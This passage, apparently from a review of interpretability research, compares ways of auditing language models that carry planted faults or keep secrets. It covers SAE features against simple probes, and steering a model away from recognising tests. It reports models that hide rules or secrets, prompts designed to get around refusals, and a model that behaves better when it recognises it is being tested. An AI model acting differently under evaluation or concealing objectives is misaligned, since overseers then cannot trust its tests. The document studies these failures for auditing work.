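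*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking for models that each keep a secret, such as a word they must not reveal. Methods that read the activations did better than plain questioning but worse than prompts designed to get around the models' refusals. When someone asks for the secret directly, a model can refuse without computing it, so its activations may not contain it. Lists of words decoded from the activations were more helpful than descriptions of autoencoder features.

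### How the test models were made

The results of these contests depend on how researchers plant the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in medical question-answering models. (In this field, a "model organism" is a model with a deliberate fault.) The biases were towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving Asian patients low doses.

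An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models and received a score from 1 to 5 for its description of the bias. All three internal tools raised the score for racial bias. For age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the score by 0.21 points. The auditor did best without internal tools on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, where reading the output was often enough to identify it.

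Careless training can give tools that examine a model's internals an unfair advantage over questioning the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined an earlier set of models that follow a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' developers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and at least one could no longer give any reason when asked. An auditor who can only talk to such a model is at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with how well the model hides its rule.

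A damaged model's activations can also be harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car-buying models with a method that did less harm to their other abilities. A simple way of decoding words from activations then tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. This is only a correlation, and in the medical models the pattern differed from one bias to another. Still, a ranking of auditing tools may partly reflect how well they suit one way of making test models. Natural faults could be harder to find than any of these planted ones, since they weren't introduced with a narrow set of examples.

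### Simple probes against autoencoders

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that simple probes on a language model's activations detected harmful intent in requests better than detectors built on autoencoder features. The team was testing the idea that these features would make good detectors because each one is supposed to stand for a single thing. The test included requests of a different type from those in the detectors' training data. The probes also took little compute, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

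*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made the comparison on a much wider range of classification tasks. It covered conditions where a short list of meaningful features ought to help, such as few labelled examples, mislabelled examples, classes of very unequal size, or inputs that change between training and use. In all of them, detectors built on features did worse on average than an ordinary probe.

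A little algebra shows one way this can happen. If v is a probe's direction and ĥ is an autoencoder's approximation of the activations h, then

v · h = v · ĥ + v · (h − ĥ)

A detector that reads only the features has no access to the final term, which contains what the features omit. An autoencoder can leave out a rare or faint property with little effect on its reconstruction loss, and most of the signal for that property may then be in the final term. Korznikov and colleagues used their planted directions to show how much an autoencoder can miss. A probe doesn't have this problem because it is trained on the property it needs to detect.

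Features did better than ordinary methods on some individual data sets, but combining the two was not consistently better than using ordinary methods alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders also seemed promising for exposing misleading cues and poor-quality data, until the researchers found that simpler methods did about as well. The team's later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, notes that few earlier studies had made such comparisons, but adds that some future type of autoencoder may prove useful.

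These results count against autoencoders but not against examining networks' internals, because probes also use activations. The model has already computed those activations, so a probe can check every request with very little extra computation, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole request again. But a probe explains very little, since it can detect harmful intent without showing how the model recognised it or how the model will respond.

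### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on smaller tasks that stand in for those problems. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes, steering or reading a model's written reasoning, and to design something more complicated only if these fail.

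Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, citing Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers can look for a direction in the activations that goes with this recognition, push the activations the other way and see whether the behaviour changes. In Anthropic's work, this simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

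Steering a model that recognises every test is one of the best uses of internal access so far. It can show, at least roughly, how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which more tests of the same kind can't show. But steering may also change other things.

Companies describe checks of this type in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's audits also use the company's methods for describing activations in words. The descriptions these methods produce are sometimes false, so an auditor has to confirm anything alarming in some other way and can't take a harmless description as proof that the model is safe.

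Some people reject immediate usefulness as the measure of research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is almost impossible to predict what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had invented their theories. The commenter is right about scientific discoveries, but people could use the same argument to defend any research that never led anywhere. A fairer minimum standard is that research should teach us something new, whether or not it has a practical application. The analysis of clock arithmetic meets this standard because it revealed progress during training that the network's answers did not show.

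### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Another reason to look inside a network is that it may contain knowledge that people don't have. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of its knowledge and teach it to grandmasters.

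AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves. The team compared its activations for positions in the continuation it preferred with its activations for positions in a worse one. They looked for a direction v, with as few large entries as possible, that satisfied

v · h(preferred) ≥ v · h(worse)

at each step of the two continuations. Each such direction was a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero uses in choosing a plan.

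The team then discarded most of the candidates. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions in which a concept was strongly present, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version find AlphaZero's moves in other positions. To check for novelty, they tested how well each concept could be expressed with activations from AlphaZero's own games and with activations from human games, and kept the concepts that the activations from AlphaZero's games expressed better.

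In the final experiment, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. They then studied positions with AlphaZero's moves shown, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

This is an unusual success, because some of the best players in the world learned from the inside of a network. It is less clear how much the concepts contributed. Chess players had already been studying AlphaZero's published games for years, and in the experiment they again saw only positions and moves, with no explanation in words. The concepts determined which positions they studied. Measuring the value of that choice would require comparing these players with others who studied AlphaZero's moves in positions picked more simply, such as those where AlphaZero's choices differ most from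 those of strong human players. The study had only four grandmasters and compared each with their own earlier results, so it can't separate the effect of choosing positions by concept from the effect of studying AlphaZero's moves. It does show that people can pass on knowledge from a network without first being able to state it.

### What the useful cases have in common

In several of the useful cases, looking inside the network suggested what to check, and somebody then checked it from the outside. The features for AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. The Concept-Wrapper Network's low reading for cyclists was an early sign that the planner had no information about them. The car-ahead feature in GTRS suggests a test using an edited picture of a junction, though nobody has reported trying it. In AlphaZero, the concepts helped identify positions worth a grandmaster studying.

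Such suggestions help most when there are too many possible tests to try them all, and less when a helper program can easily try hundreds of inputs, as it can with a language model. The lead of the outside methods in *AuditBench* may therefore not hold for driving, where every test needs a realistic scene. A similar contest with driving networks would help to settle this. Researchers could train planners with various planted shortcuts and give auditors equal time with and without access to the activations. An auditor would win by describing a scene in which the car fails, which anyone could then check in a simulator.

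Many of the clearest results also came from narrow questions and simple tools. Removing an input answered the question about the rear camera, and steering along one direction helped with the question about recognising tests. Autoencoders are meant for the harder case where nobody knows what to ask. Probes can't replace them there because probes need labels. Other ways of coming up with suspicions, such as searching the training data or collecting a wide variety of outputs, can, and so far they have done at least as well on language models.

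A poor explanation can be worse than none, as when honesty steering gave the agent false leads. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. They also say it is unclear whether its current methods can deal with the critical failures that behavioural methods don't address well.

The evidence is weakest for repairs. The driving studies improved a score or avoided a crash by switching off features, correcting path scores or pushing activations in a chosen direction. Such an improvement is evidence of understanding only if the explanation predicted it and an uninformed change would not have produced it. For example, if Motzkus and Bernhard knew why GTRS leaves the drivable area, they could predict the kinds of road on which it will do so again, and their repair should help on those roads and make little difference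 on others. None of the three driving studies reports such a test.
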